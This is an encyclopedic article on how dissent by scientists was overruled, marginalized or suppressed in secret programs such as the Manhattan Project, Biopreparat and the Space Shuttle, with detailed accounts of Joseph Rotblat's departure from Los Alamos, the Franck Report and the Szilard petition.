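# Suppression of scientific dissent in wartime and crisis programs

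## The programs, and what counts as suppressing dissent

Dissent in a scientific or engineering program occurs when someone with relevant expertise objects to a decision or plan of the program they work in or advise. States that rushed to build weapons and spacecraft employed many thousands of scientists and engineers. Some objected to dropping an atomic bomb on a city without warning, to official assurances about radioactive fallout, or to launching a rocket on a freezing morning. Sometimes their superiors changed the plan or decision. At other times they argued back and went ahead, locked the objection in a safe, cut the critic's budget, or withdrew the critic's permission to do the work.

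Better judgment by senior managers could have helped when they read a warning and misjudged it, but not when the warning never reached them. People tend to call all of these cases suppression, which hides this practical difference.

Brian Martin's *Dissent in science* (2014) defines dissent as any questioning or challenging of an established idea, practice or policy, which includes protests against wars and school rules. The narrower definition covers only insiders and advisers, who know things that outsiders cannot know. The program they criticize often pays them and controls what they may read.

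### The programs

The Manhattan Project was the American effort, with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Army set up its Manhattan Engineer District on August 13, 1942, and on September 17 gave command to Leslie Groves, an Army officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. According to the Department of Energy (2010), the project had plenty of money but too little time, and its leaders feared that Germany was ahead. Groves froze factory designs before the research was finished and skipped the pilot plants that normally come between laboratory and factory. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to a shorter history by the Department of Energy.

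Congress then debated whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy, and chose civilians. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five commissioners, took over the project's laboratories and plants in 1947 and was responsible for both nuclear weapons and nuclear power. In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law splitting the AEC into two agencies, which the Department of Energy says began on January 19, 1975.

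On January 5, 1972, President Richard Nixon directed James Fletcher, the head of NASA, to develop the Space Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft. NASA gave overall management to its center in Houston. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the solid rocket boosters, according to a NASA account of the propulsion work. A private contractor, Morton Thiokol, supplied them, according to the European Space Agency's *Space Shuttle timeline*. A Thiokol engineer who distrusted a booster therefore had his own managers above him, then Marshall, then Houston. The shuttles flew from 1981 to 2011. They never delivered the cheap spaceflight their backers had hoped for, according to Science News' *50 years ago, NASA’s space shuttle program got the green light*.

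Biopreparat, a Soviet agency created in April 1974, developed biological weapons under the cover of a civilian organization. Its institutes, workshops and production plants employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. General Yury Kalinin directed it through the 1980s, and Kanatzhan Alibekov, an army colonel and microbiologist, became his first deputy.

AI labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI dates from 2015, Anthropic from 2021 and Google DeepMind, under its present name, from 2023. Executives and boards run them, and the law treats their secrets mainly as commercial ones, but the distinction between company and state secrets is becoming less clear. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The American Bazaar reported that it tells federal agencies to set up a classified process for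 deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release. A lab employee who helps the government test these models could hold state secrets as well as company ones.

Only the Manhattan Project ran during a declared war. The AEC and Biopreparat worked under Cold War rivalry, the shuttle program was under pressure to keep to a launch schedule, and the AI labs were competing with one another. All of them could tell a critic that there was no time, though this was easier to believe in 1942 than in most of the later cases.

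### Classification, clearance and need-to-know

Classification is a legal marking that makes it an offence to show information to people who aren't authorized to see it. *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order by President Barack Obama published by the Information Security Oversight Office, sets out the general American rules. An official marks a document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To read the document, a person must have a security clearance, which is the government's finding that they are eligible to see secrets, as well as a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. A need to know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the information for an authorized task, so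 a physicist with the highest clearance may still not be allowed to read a report from another laboratory.

These rules give critics some formal protection. Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. People with lawful access to a document may challenge its marking, and agencies must protect them from retribution and tell them of their right to appeal to an interagency panel. But the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), calls overclassification "rampant" and blames the lack of objective standards. She notes that in 2017, the last year with figures, the government's oversight office counted 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million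 derivative ones, in which someone carries an existing marking over into a new document. Harper is arguing for reform, and these figures don't measure how much of that classification was wrong. A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, covers nuclear weapons information.

Groves enforced need-to-know unusually strictly. Manhattan Project workers learned only what their task required and could discuss it only with designated supervisors, and no one could travel between sites without his permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Many learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Scientists disliked the system because they were used to discussing their work. At the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia for the senior staff. In *Documents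 from Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein interprets Oppenheimer's June 1943 memo about the colloquia as an attempt to find a middle ground between free exchange and what Groves wanted.

Such a system hampers dissent even when nobody intends it to. A machinist who does not know that the product is a bomb cannot object to building it. A physicist who does know is allowed to discuss it only with people who have the same access, and so has trouble finding out how many colleagues share a concern about it.

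Clearance also gives officials power over the person who needs it. In early 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, a leading scientist in the uranium work, because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science office, overrode the refusal on security grounds. According to Wellerstein's account of his letter, Bush thought that scientists who might be security risks were perhaps better inside the project, under a secrecy oath and observation, where they could disclose less.

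A critic inside the project could not easily turn to Congress either. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel of Michigan, who had heard rumors of a substance that could burn Berlin for a year, demanded an explanation from Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and threatened to attack the budget. Stimson told him nothing, and Engel eventually gave way. Wellerstein writes that project leaders feared Congress could stop the work, which the Germans probably could not do. The Department of Energy's history calls this secrecy an overwhelming advantage because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics.

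There was some reason for secrecy. Steven Aftergood (2014) of the Federation of American Scientists, a critic of government secrecy, reports that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. He adds that its methods, such as compartmentalization, hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress, became the model for secret programs during the Cold War and after.

### Four questions to ask of an objection

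"Suppressing dissent" often refers to four different things. They differ in whether the objection reached the person deciding, whether it arrived in time, whether anyone answered it on its merits, and what happened to the person who made it.

Overruling means that the decision-maker hears an objection, weighs it and decides against it. Marginalization means leaving dissenters free to speak but taking away the audience, funding, staff or standing that made their objection count. Suppression means stopping an objection from reaching the decision-maker or the public. Retaliation means penalizing someone for dissenting.

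| | Did it reach the person deciding? | In time? | Answered on its merits? | What happened to the dissenter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Marginalization | Often, but with less weight | Often | Seldom | Keeps the job, loses influence |
| Suppression on the way to the decision-maker | No, or only after the decision | No | No | Anything, including nothing |
| Retaliation | Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes or no | A penalty |

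A supervisor who holds a memo until after the decision has suppressed it, even if the full memo arrives later. Lateness does not count as suppression if the author simply wrote the memo too late. A decision-maker who receives an objection in time, but doesn't answer it or retaliate against its author, has ignored it. This becomes marginalization only if the author has lost standing.

Much of the scholarship defines suppression differently. Martin (2012), in *Suppression of Dissent*, describes direct suppression as action to stop or penalize a person or activity that a powerful group sees as a threat, which covers both censoring a report and sacking its author. Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, makes suppression a moral term. He uses "impedance" for every effort to reduce the credibility of a claim that challenges the mainstream, and "suppression" for impedance that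 breaks the accepted standards of scientific conduct. This definition works well enough for studying journals and universities. In a secret weapons program, though, the law itself forbids scientists to publish, so scholars would have to decide whether the law was right before they could say whether suppression had occurred. A descriptive definition lets them record that an official stopped an objection and then ask whether the official had good reason.

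Retaliation is hard to prove because employers seldom give dissent as the reason for a dismissal. Martin's "double standard test", which Delborne quotes, compares a dissident's treatment with that of other scientists with similar records. Delborne's example is David Lewis, a scientist at the US Environmental Protection Agency who published research questioning the safety of spreading sewage sludge on land. The agency denied him a promotion after applying ethics rules about the size of print in a publication disclaimer. The Department of Labor found that action discriminatory and unlawful.

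A chilling effect is silence among people who saw someone else punished but were not punished themselves. It is hard to measure because there is no objection to which the four questions can be applied. Delborne cites Joanna Kempner's interviews with thirty scientists at the National Institutes of Health who had been caught up in a political attack on federally funded research. Half of them later removed controversial words from their research proposals, and about a quarter avoided controversial topics altogether. Because all thirty had been caught up in the attack themselves, the figures are weaker evidence about people who only watched.

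A hypothetical case shows the differences between overruling, suppression, marginalization and retaliation. A chemist at a state explosives plant finds that a new compound warms up in storage. She writes to the plant's director, who must decide that week whether to fill the depots. He has two other chemists repeat the measurement, and they find less warming. He sends her his reasons in writing and fills the depots. So far he has only overruled her. He also stamps the memo Secret, perhaps for the sound reason that it contains the formula, so the council of the town beside the largest depot never sees it. He has now suppressed the objection as far as the public is concerned. In the spring he drops her from the safety committee, which is marginalization. In the summer he ends her contract but renews those of two colleagues with similar records, which looks very much like retaliation. A third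 colleague, who has noticed the same warming in another compound, does not report it. These labels apply whether or not a depot ever catches fire.

### Why being overruled is not evidence of suppression

When experts disagree, some of them will lose the argument, and losing is not proof of suppression. Late in 1942 a review committee under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology toured the bomb project's laboratories. In Berkeley the physicist Ernest Lawrence argued passionately for his electromagnetic method of separating uranium. The committee heard him out and recommended only a small plant. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's scientific leaders, thought the committee was wrong, and the two sides compromised.

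DuPont is a clearer example of dissent that was overruled but not suppressed. That autumn Groves asked the chemical company to take on the plutonium plant. Its managers warned him that nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work, that mass production could not begin before 1945, and that they thought the chances of success were low. Groves listened and went ahead, with DuPont as his builder. The objection reached him before he decided, and the company suffered no penalty for it. The forecast proved too pessimistic, since a plutonium bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki in August 1945, but DuPont's objection would still count as overruled if the plant had failed.

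Dissenters in a hurried program sometimes want it to move faster. In 1941 Lawrence complained that the government's uranium research was too slow. Bush concluded that he was largely right and made him an adviser to the head of the research, and Lawrence's laboratory soon received funding.

A hearing can be a sham. A manager who has already decided can invite the critic in, listen and carry on, and the answers to the first two questions will still look good. The third question, whether the objection was answered on its merits, is the most useful for detecting this. A repeated measurement or a counter-calculation is such an answer. "We have no time" may be a good reason to proceed, especially in a war, but it doesn't address whether the critic is right. Even this is hard to check in secret programs, because the reply to a classified objection is usually classified too, and a historian who finds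 no reply in the archive cannot be sure that nobody wrote one.

Proof that dissenters were suppressed does not show that they were right. Delborne points to studies of parapsychology, the search for telepathy and similar powers, which found that its researchers faced double standards when they sought publication, funding and recognition. He does not conclude that telepathy exists, and he allows that scientists may be rational to demand stronger evidence for claims that would upset accepted ideas.

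## Exit, voice and loyalty inside secret programs

Scientists who object to the program they work in can leave, argue from inside, or keep quiet and carry on. The economist Albert Hirschman set out a general theory of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), writing mostly about customers, party members and citizens, and only briefly about government officials. He used "exit" to mean leaving an organization, "voice" to mean trying to change it from within by complaint, argument or protest, and "loyalty" to mean the attachment that makes members slower to leave.

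### How exit and voice affect each other

When customers or employees leave, managers learn that something is wrong but often have to guess what. People who use voice give the reason, though this takes time and effort and they sometimes lose their managers' goodwill. Hirschman was puzzled that Nigeria's state railways ran badly despite competition from trucks, which should have forced them to improve. He argued that the shippers who cared most about good service switched to trucks first, so the railways lost the customers who would have complained loudest, while public money covered the lost revenue. A laboratory can lose its best critics in the same way, because the scientist who resigns on principle is probably the one who would have objected to the next bad decision.

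Yet the possibility of leaving also strengthens voice. A director has good reason to listen to a chemist who could walk out and whose work nobody else can do. If everyone knows that she will never leave, the director risks little by ignoring her. Hirschman thought loyalty could help, because loyal members put off leaving and use the time to argue. But they must still be able to imagine leaving, or their arguments no longer carry a threat.

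Leaving also works badly when the harm still affects people after they leave. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. Hirschman thought such people might stay far too long because they believe they can prevent something worse, and this belief tends to strengthen as the organization's conduct deteriorates.

Hirschman had in mind the officials under President Lyndon Johnson who disagreed with the Vietnam War but did not resign in protest. Drawing on an essay by James Thomson, a former White House aide, he described how the administration domesticated its doubters. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, became the recognized devil's advocate. Johnson greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Colleagues knew in advance what these men would say and could discount it. The arrangement let the dissenters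 feel they had done their duty and everyone else feel they had heard both sides. In return for this role, he argued, the dissenters gave up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign and say why.

### What secrecy changes

Unlike Hirschman's dissatisfied customer, who can write to a newspaper, a scientist in a secret program has no lawful outside audience, so officials can ignore an objection without risking embarrassment. Resigning does not restore the freedom to speak, because secrecy oaths and criminal penalties still apply to people who have left. Former insiders also lose access to new information, so officials can dismiss them as out of date. When the state blocks both lawful speech and lawful departure, some people flee, like the Soviet scientists who described Biopreparat only after reaching the West.

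Need-to-know rules also hide agreement among scientists. Twenty physicists may share a doubt while each thinks nobody else has it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In an open laboratory, they might discover their agreement through casual conversation.

A threat to leave can carry more weight in a secret program because finding and clearing a replacement takes months. But anyone who leaves takes secrets along, so security officers have reason to treat the threat as a danger. Vannevar Bush preferred to keep suspect scientists inside for much the same reason.

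### When speaking is worth the risk

Under a simple rule that combines these effects, a person speaks if p × B is greater than c, where p is the chance that speaking changes the decision, B is the value the person puts on that change, and c is the expected penalty.

Suppose a physicist values stopping a plan at 100 units and keeping her post at 10. She thinks a memo from her would have a 1 percent chance of stopping the plan and a 50 percent chance of losing her the post. The memo's expected benefit is 0.01 × 100, or 1, and its expected penalty is 0.5 × 10, or 5, so she stays silent. She would need a better than 5 percent chance of success to write it.

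Now suppose that seventy scientists could sign a petition, as many as signed the one that the physicist Leo Szilard circulated in July 1945, and that seventy names would have a 14 percent chance of stopping the plan. If all the names count equally, each adds 0.2 percentage points. A scientist who values stopping the plan at 100 units therefore gains only 0.2 units by adding her name, which is less than the value of the lone memo, even though the whole petition is worth 14 units to her. She signs only if the expected penalty falls below 0.2, and it might, because a laboratory can dismiss one physicist much more easily than seventy. If her chance of losing the post falls to one in a hundred, the penalty is 0.1 and she signs.

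The seventy scientists could also agree to sign only if all of them do. There would then be no petition if any one of them refused, so each can count the full 14 percent.

| | Chance her choice adds (p) | p × B | Expected penalty (c) | Does she speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1% | 1 | 5 | No |
| One of seventy, same penalty as alone | 0.2% | 0.2 | 5 | No |
| One of seventy, safety in numbers | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes |
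| Seventy who sign only if all do | 14% | 14 | 5 | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether critics can find one another. A pact works even if the penalty stays high, but compartmentalization makes it the hardest arrangement to reach. A credible threat to resign would help a lone critic by raising p. If the physicist runs a machine that nobody else understands, her threat might raise the chance from 1 percent to 8 percent, which is above 5 percent.

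Research on ordinary workplaces points to similar factors. According to The Psychologist, Marcia Miceli and colleagues suggested in 2012 work that employers do more than protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Employers could also teach staff what counts as sufficient evidence, discourage co-workers from dismissing concerns, and give people a greater sense of leverage. Leverage is close to p in the rule, and colleagues' scorn is part of c.

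People seldom know any of these quantities, and the rule fits some people poorly. Someone may speak out or leave with no hope of changing anything, because going along has become unbearable.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist from Warsaw, seems to have been such a person. He was working in Liverpool under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, when Germany invaded Poland in 1939. He already suspected that an atomic bomb was possible, and he persuaded himself that the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his own. Early in 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos, which Chadwick led. He refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves made an exception for him.

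In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were then America's allies and were losing thousands of people a day on the Eastern Front. Rotblat did not vouch for the exact words. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he gave a milder version in which subduing the Soviets was one purpose among others. The remark is plausible, because Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge of the project he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis.

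Rotblat stayed for another eight months. He talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who feared a nuclear arms race between East and West, and he grew increasingly unhappy. By his account in the interview, the decisive news came in October 1944, when Chadwick told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave. Chadwick disagreed and warned that leaving would cause trouble with the Americans, but eventually took the request to Captain Peer de Silva, the site's head of intelligence.

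De Silva showed Chadwick a thick dossier. Agents had followed Rotblat for months and believed he was a spy. According to the dossier, he had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, fly to Poland, and parachute into the Soviet-held part with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe. He said that he was helping her through a period of distress and that Chadwick had given him permission, though the visits broke a security rule. The agents had dated the conversations they reported, and Rotblat could show that some of the dates were impossible. De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless.

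He nevertheless insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife Tola, whom he had left in Poland in 1939. The worry was real, and she did not survive the war. Rotblat's colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing his reasons, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A writer who had corresponded with Rotblat wrote in The New York Review of Books in November 2005 that security officials had threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues the truth. Rotblat mentioned the ban in 1985 but not a threat of arrest.

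The security officers had some grounds for concern. Rotblat was a foreign citizen who intended to go home, and Soviet troops were taking over his country. Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British team, was passing secrets to Moscow, although nobody at Los Alamos had caught him. These facts could justify watching Rotblat, but not relying on reports of conversations that never took place.

De Silva could also have defended the ban on Rotblat explaining why he was leaving, since what the Allies knew about the German program was secret. But the ban kept Rotblat's colleagues from learning a fact that might have changed their minds. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, has suggested that Groves tried to limit the spread of this news to keep the scientists working. Whatever the motive, the ban suppressed Rotblat's objection among the people most likely to share it. It is harder to say that anyone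 retaliated against him, because the surveillance began before he asked to leave and Chadwick had a good position waiting for him in Liverpool.

Rotblat told the story publicly only in 1985, more than forty years after he left. The ban explains only part of that silence. He told his interviewer that he had felt free to talk about such matters once he was back in Britain, but for a long time he did not want to. He wrote the 1985 article only after an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him.

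Rotblat's account has weak points. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reported an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarreling with the British over French scientists in the project who wanted to visit Paris, where their former chief was a known Communist. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing all non-British members from his team. But Wellerstein dates this quarrel to December 1944, so if Rotblat was right about October, it could have hastened his departure but not prompted it. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the 1985 article allowed, "but no less noble".

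*Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports in its abstract that Rotblat's own papers contradict parts of his story. He wrote that a box containing all his documents from Los Alamos vanished on a train between Washington and New York, but many of his papers from the laboratory are now in an archive in Cambridge. This gives little reason to doubt that he objected to the work, but the simple version, in which he heard the news about Germany and left, rests largely on what he remembered four decades later.

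Rotblat thought that most of the colleagues who stayed had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Those who did have qualms gave him various reasons for staying. Many were curious to see whether the calculations would prove right, and wanted to put off any debate until after the first test. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. A few physicists had refused to join the project at all. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, names Max Born and Lise Meitner among them, and describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left Los Alamos once the German danger had passed.

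### How many people report

Rotblat is a single case, and people who stay silent leave few records. In 2012 the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published an experiment in which they put 149 people in a similar position and recorded what each one did.

The participants were students in the Netherlands. An experimenter told each of them about a planned study of sensory deprivation, in which people spend long periods cut off from sights and sounds, and made its dangers clear. He then asked the student to write a message persuading others at the college to take part, and said he intended to hide the risks from them. The student could write the message or refuse, and could also report the study by ticking a box on a form from the university's research ethics committee and dropping it into a mailbox.

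Of the 149 students, 77 percent wrote the message, 14 percent refused, and 9 percent reported the experimenter. The researchers then described the situation to a separate group of 138 people and asked what they would do. Only 4 percent thought they would obey. The personality measures did not distinguish those who obeyed from those who refused or reported.

This should caution anyone who feels sure they would have spoken up at Los Alamos. Fewer than one in ten students reported the request, though it was plainly wrong and reporting it carried almost no penalty. Still, they had only minutes to think and no colleagues to consult. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023), a review of laboratory methods, defines whistleblowing as disclosure by members of an organization. Students who come in for one session barely fit that definition. They have no career or friendships to lose,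 but they also lack the expertise and standing that lead insiders to expect to be heard.

A later experiment with 600 students in Palermo bears more directly on compartmentalization. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, used a similar request and varied the setting. In one version, two actors posing as fellow students objected aloud and refused to write. In another, the experimenter mentioned that some earlier students had refused. The researchers list the physical presence of other rebels, but not reports of absent ones, among the conditions that made disobedience more likely. They also cite two variations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give electric shocks to a stranger. Among participants who watched someone go to the maximum voltage, 92 percent did the same, while 90 percent of those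 who watched several people refuse also refused. If this carries over to secret laboratories, a rumor that someone in another building has objected will prompt much less disobedience than a colleague who objects in the same room.

### Staying on

Critics of Hirschman have pointed out that exit and voice are not mutually exclusive. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1974 that people make two separate choices, whether to stay or leave and whether to speak or keep silent. A person can resign loudly, as Hirschman wished the Vietnam doubters had done, or quietly, as Rotblat did. Hirschman later accepted that exit and voice can reinforce each other. Writing in 1993 about the collapse of East Germany, he described how the flight of thousands of citizens in 1989 encouraged those who remained to demonstrate.

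In the 1980s Caryl Rusbult, Dan Farrell and their colleagues added a fourth response, neglect, in which workers stay and don't complain, but come in late, lose interest and let mistakes through. Neglect is easy to confuse with loyalty from outside, because in both cases the person stays and says nothing. In a secret program this confusion could be serious, since a manager might take a disheartened safety engineer's silence for approval.

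Public Books' *Listen Closely* identifies another weakness, Hirschman's assumption that governments and firms would heed what they heard. If they do not, the case for staying inside is much weaker, though still serious. People who stay keep their access to information and decision-makers, and they may be able to soften a plan they cannot stop. If they leave, someone with fewer scruples may replace them. They can also resign only once, but may get several chances to influence decisions if they stay.

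Suppose an insider's public resignation has a 10 percent chance of changing a decision worth 100 units, for an expected value of 10. If she stays, she expects a say in three later decisions of the same importance, with a 5 percent chance of changing each. Staying is then the better choice, with an expected value of 15, but only if she speaks up each time. If she keeps quiet all three times to save her influence for later, staying is worth nothing. Thomson saw officials in Washington keep quiet on one issue to remain effective on the next, and called this the "effectiveness trap".

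Staying to influence a program also works only while some decisions remain open. Many of the scientists Rotblat described meant to join the debate about using the bomb once they had seen it work. They had three weeks between the test on July 16, 1945, and the first use of the bomb, at Hiroshima on August 6.

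## Objections sent up the chain: the Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Well before the July 1945 test, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Manhattan Project's branch at the University of Chicago, began arguing about how the bomb should be used. Leo Szilard, the laboratory's chief physicist, had a stronger claim than most to be heard in Washington. He had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and in 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Franklin Roosevelt to develop atomic energy. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, whom the new president, Harry Truman, was about to appoint Secretary of State. Byrnes refused to share it with Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

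Byrnes also represented Truman on the Interim Committee, which Stimson set up in May and chaired, to advise on wartime controls, publicity and postwar policy for atomic energy. Its members included Bush, Conant and Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy. Four physicists advised it as a Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Arthur Compton. Compton also directed the Chicago scientists, so their objections normally went to Washington through him.

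The committee's official tasks did not include considering the use of the bomb, but its members considered it anyway. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) records that on May 31 they agreed the best target would be a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. They also discussed the problem of "undesirable scientists". On June 1 they concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. Compton briefed the Chicago staff on their findings the next day.

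### The Franck Report

The briefing prompted a flurry of meetings in Chicago. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard. The committee finished a 16-page report on June 11. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, later credited Franck and Szilard with the report's emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the claim that the United States could not keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. British, French and Russian physicists already knew the basic science, and a country as large as Russia almost certainly had its own uranium. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. This forecast held up well, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The report also argued that a larger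 arsenal would not make America safe, because an enemy that struck first could destroy its crowded cities at one blow. The only defenses the committee saw were an international agreement with real inspection and the scattering of American industry and people across the country.

An agreement would depend on trust, and the committee thought few nations would trust a country that had built such a weapon in secret and then used it without warning. It therefore proposed a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. If Japan fought on, the United States might still use the bomb, provided the allies and the American public approved. The committee also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to resist, because ordinary bombing would already have burned down most of its big cities.

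The Franck Report recommended a demonstration only if the country's leaders saw some hope of international control. Otherwise it advised keeping the bomb hidden and lengthening America's lead, because even a demonstration would start the arms race early. It admitted that secrets might leak during the wait and that public support for the work might fade. Above all, it urged the highest political leaders to weigh the question and not leave it to "military tacticians alone".

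### The answer from Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was away, so Franck left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a covering note, objecting that the committee had not considered "the probable net saving of many lives" and that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

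Compton's first criticism was not quite fair. Franck and his colleagues had mentioned saving American lives and argued that a loss of trust abroad might outweigh it. But they had not tried to estimate how many lives were at stake, so Compton could reasonably think they had passed over the matter too quickly. His second criticism reflected a real disagreement, because the committee expected a demonstration to warn the world and he evidently did not.

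It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that the Chicago scientists lived behind "a kind of soundproof wall". They could write to Washington, or go there and talk to somebody, but they never got any reaction.

The Scientific Panel replied to the idea of a demonstration, though not to Franck. Its four physicists told the committee that scientists disagreed (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945*). Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, and others wanted immediate military use to save American lives. The panel leaned toward military use, writing that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". It also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand, and said it had no special competence in political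 and military problems.

The panel's four members did not mention the Franck Report by name. According to a Stanford University timeline, Compton took copies to Los Alamos on June 14 for the other three, so they would have had it in front of them. If so, they answered only part of it. Franck's committee wanted a demonstration because it would make a postwar agreement easier to reach, and had not claimed that it would end the war. On the question of a postwar agreement, the panel said only that some colleagues believed military use would improve the international prospects, and sided with them.

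On June 21 the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier decision. According to the wording in Ptak (2008), it recommended using the bomb at the earliest opportunity, without warning, on a military installation or war plant next to homes. *The Franck Report and Its Critics* describes how the committee adopted a weaker form of the panel's advice about allies, recommending that Truman mention to the Soviets at the coming Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon.

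One dissenter, Bard, did get to see the president. He had come to disagree with the decision to give no warning, and left his post on July 1. He then told Truman at the White House that the Navy had already bottled up Japan and that an invasion would not be necessary. Truman assured him that he had considered an invasion carefully. This account comes from an article by Alice Kimball Smith, which Howard Gest quotes at length in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Gest was a young chemist at the project's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee in 1945 and signed a petition there.

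### Two versions of a petition

By July Szilard no longer expected to change the government's mind. He drafted a petition to Truman so that scientists could put their moral opposition on record. In Szilard (1945), *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he asked colleagues at other sites to offer it to every member of their groups, "however small the chance" that it would influence events. He wrote that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives and liberty by doing so. Scientists in the project, he argued, risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge.

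Szilard wrote two main versions of his petition. In the first, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". He called them a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and pointed out that American aircraft were already burning Japanese cities with methods that Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England. Fifty-nine people at the Chicago laboratory signed this version, dated July 3.

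Szilard softened the petition to win more support. The final text of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), omitted both of those passages. Szilard now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, he asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. He also warned that rival powers might one day threaten American cities with the same weapon, and argued that America's lead obliged it to show restraint.

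The final version had 70 signatures, a net gain of only eleven. The change also seems to have lost the petition some support. A list in Szilard's papers at the UC San Diego Library names some of the first version's signers, and at least six of them do not appear on the second, though they may have been away that week.

The petition's signers ranged from a technician to the director of the biology division and Eugene Wigner, one of the project's leading physicists. Twenty were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants. Franck and four others on his seven-member committee did not sign. The two members who did were Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a doctor.

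Scientists elsewhere signed their own versions of the petition. One, dated July 13 and signed by 18 people, would have allowed use of the bomb only after convincing warnings about a new weapon and only if the allies shared the responsibility. At Oak Ridge, Gest found 67 signatures under a text asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. He counted about 152 signatures across all versions, using a figure of 67 for Chicago.

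Military authorities stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, arguing that anyone who read it could infer that the project had a usable bomb. Some of the staff there agreed with them. A counter-petition, of which Szilard's file holds a copy, asked whether soldiers were not entitled to the weapons that scientists had designed for them. It called on the government to use the bomb at once if doing so could save "even a handful of American lives", and it too complained that Szilard had endangered the project's security.

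### Los Alamos

The petition never circulated at Los Alamos. Szilard had sent it to Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian physicist, who showed it to Oppenheimer. Teller later told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating it by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure of that kind. Teller said he was ashamed of having given in.

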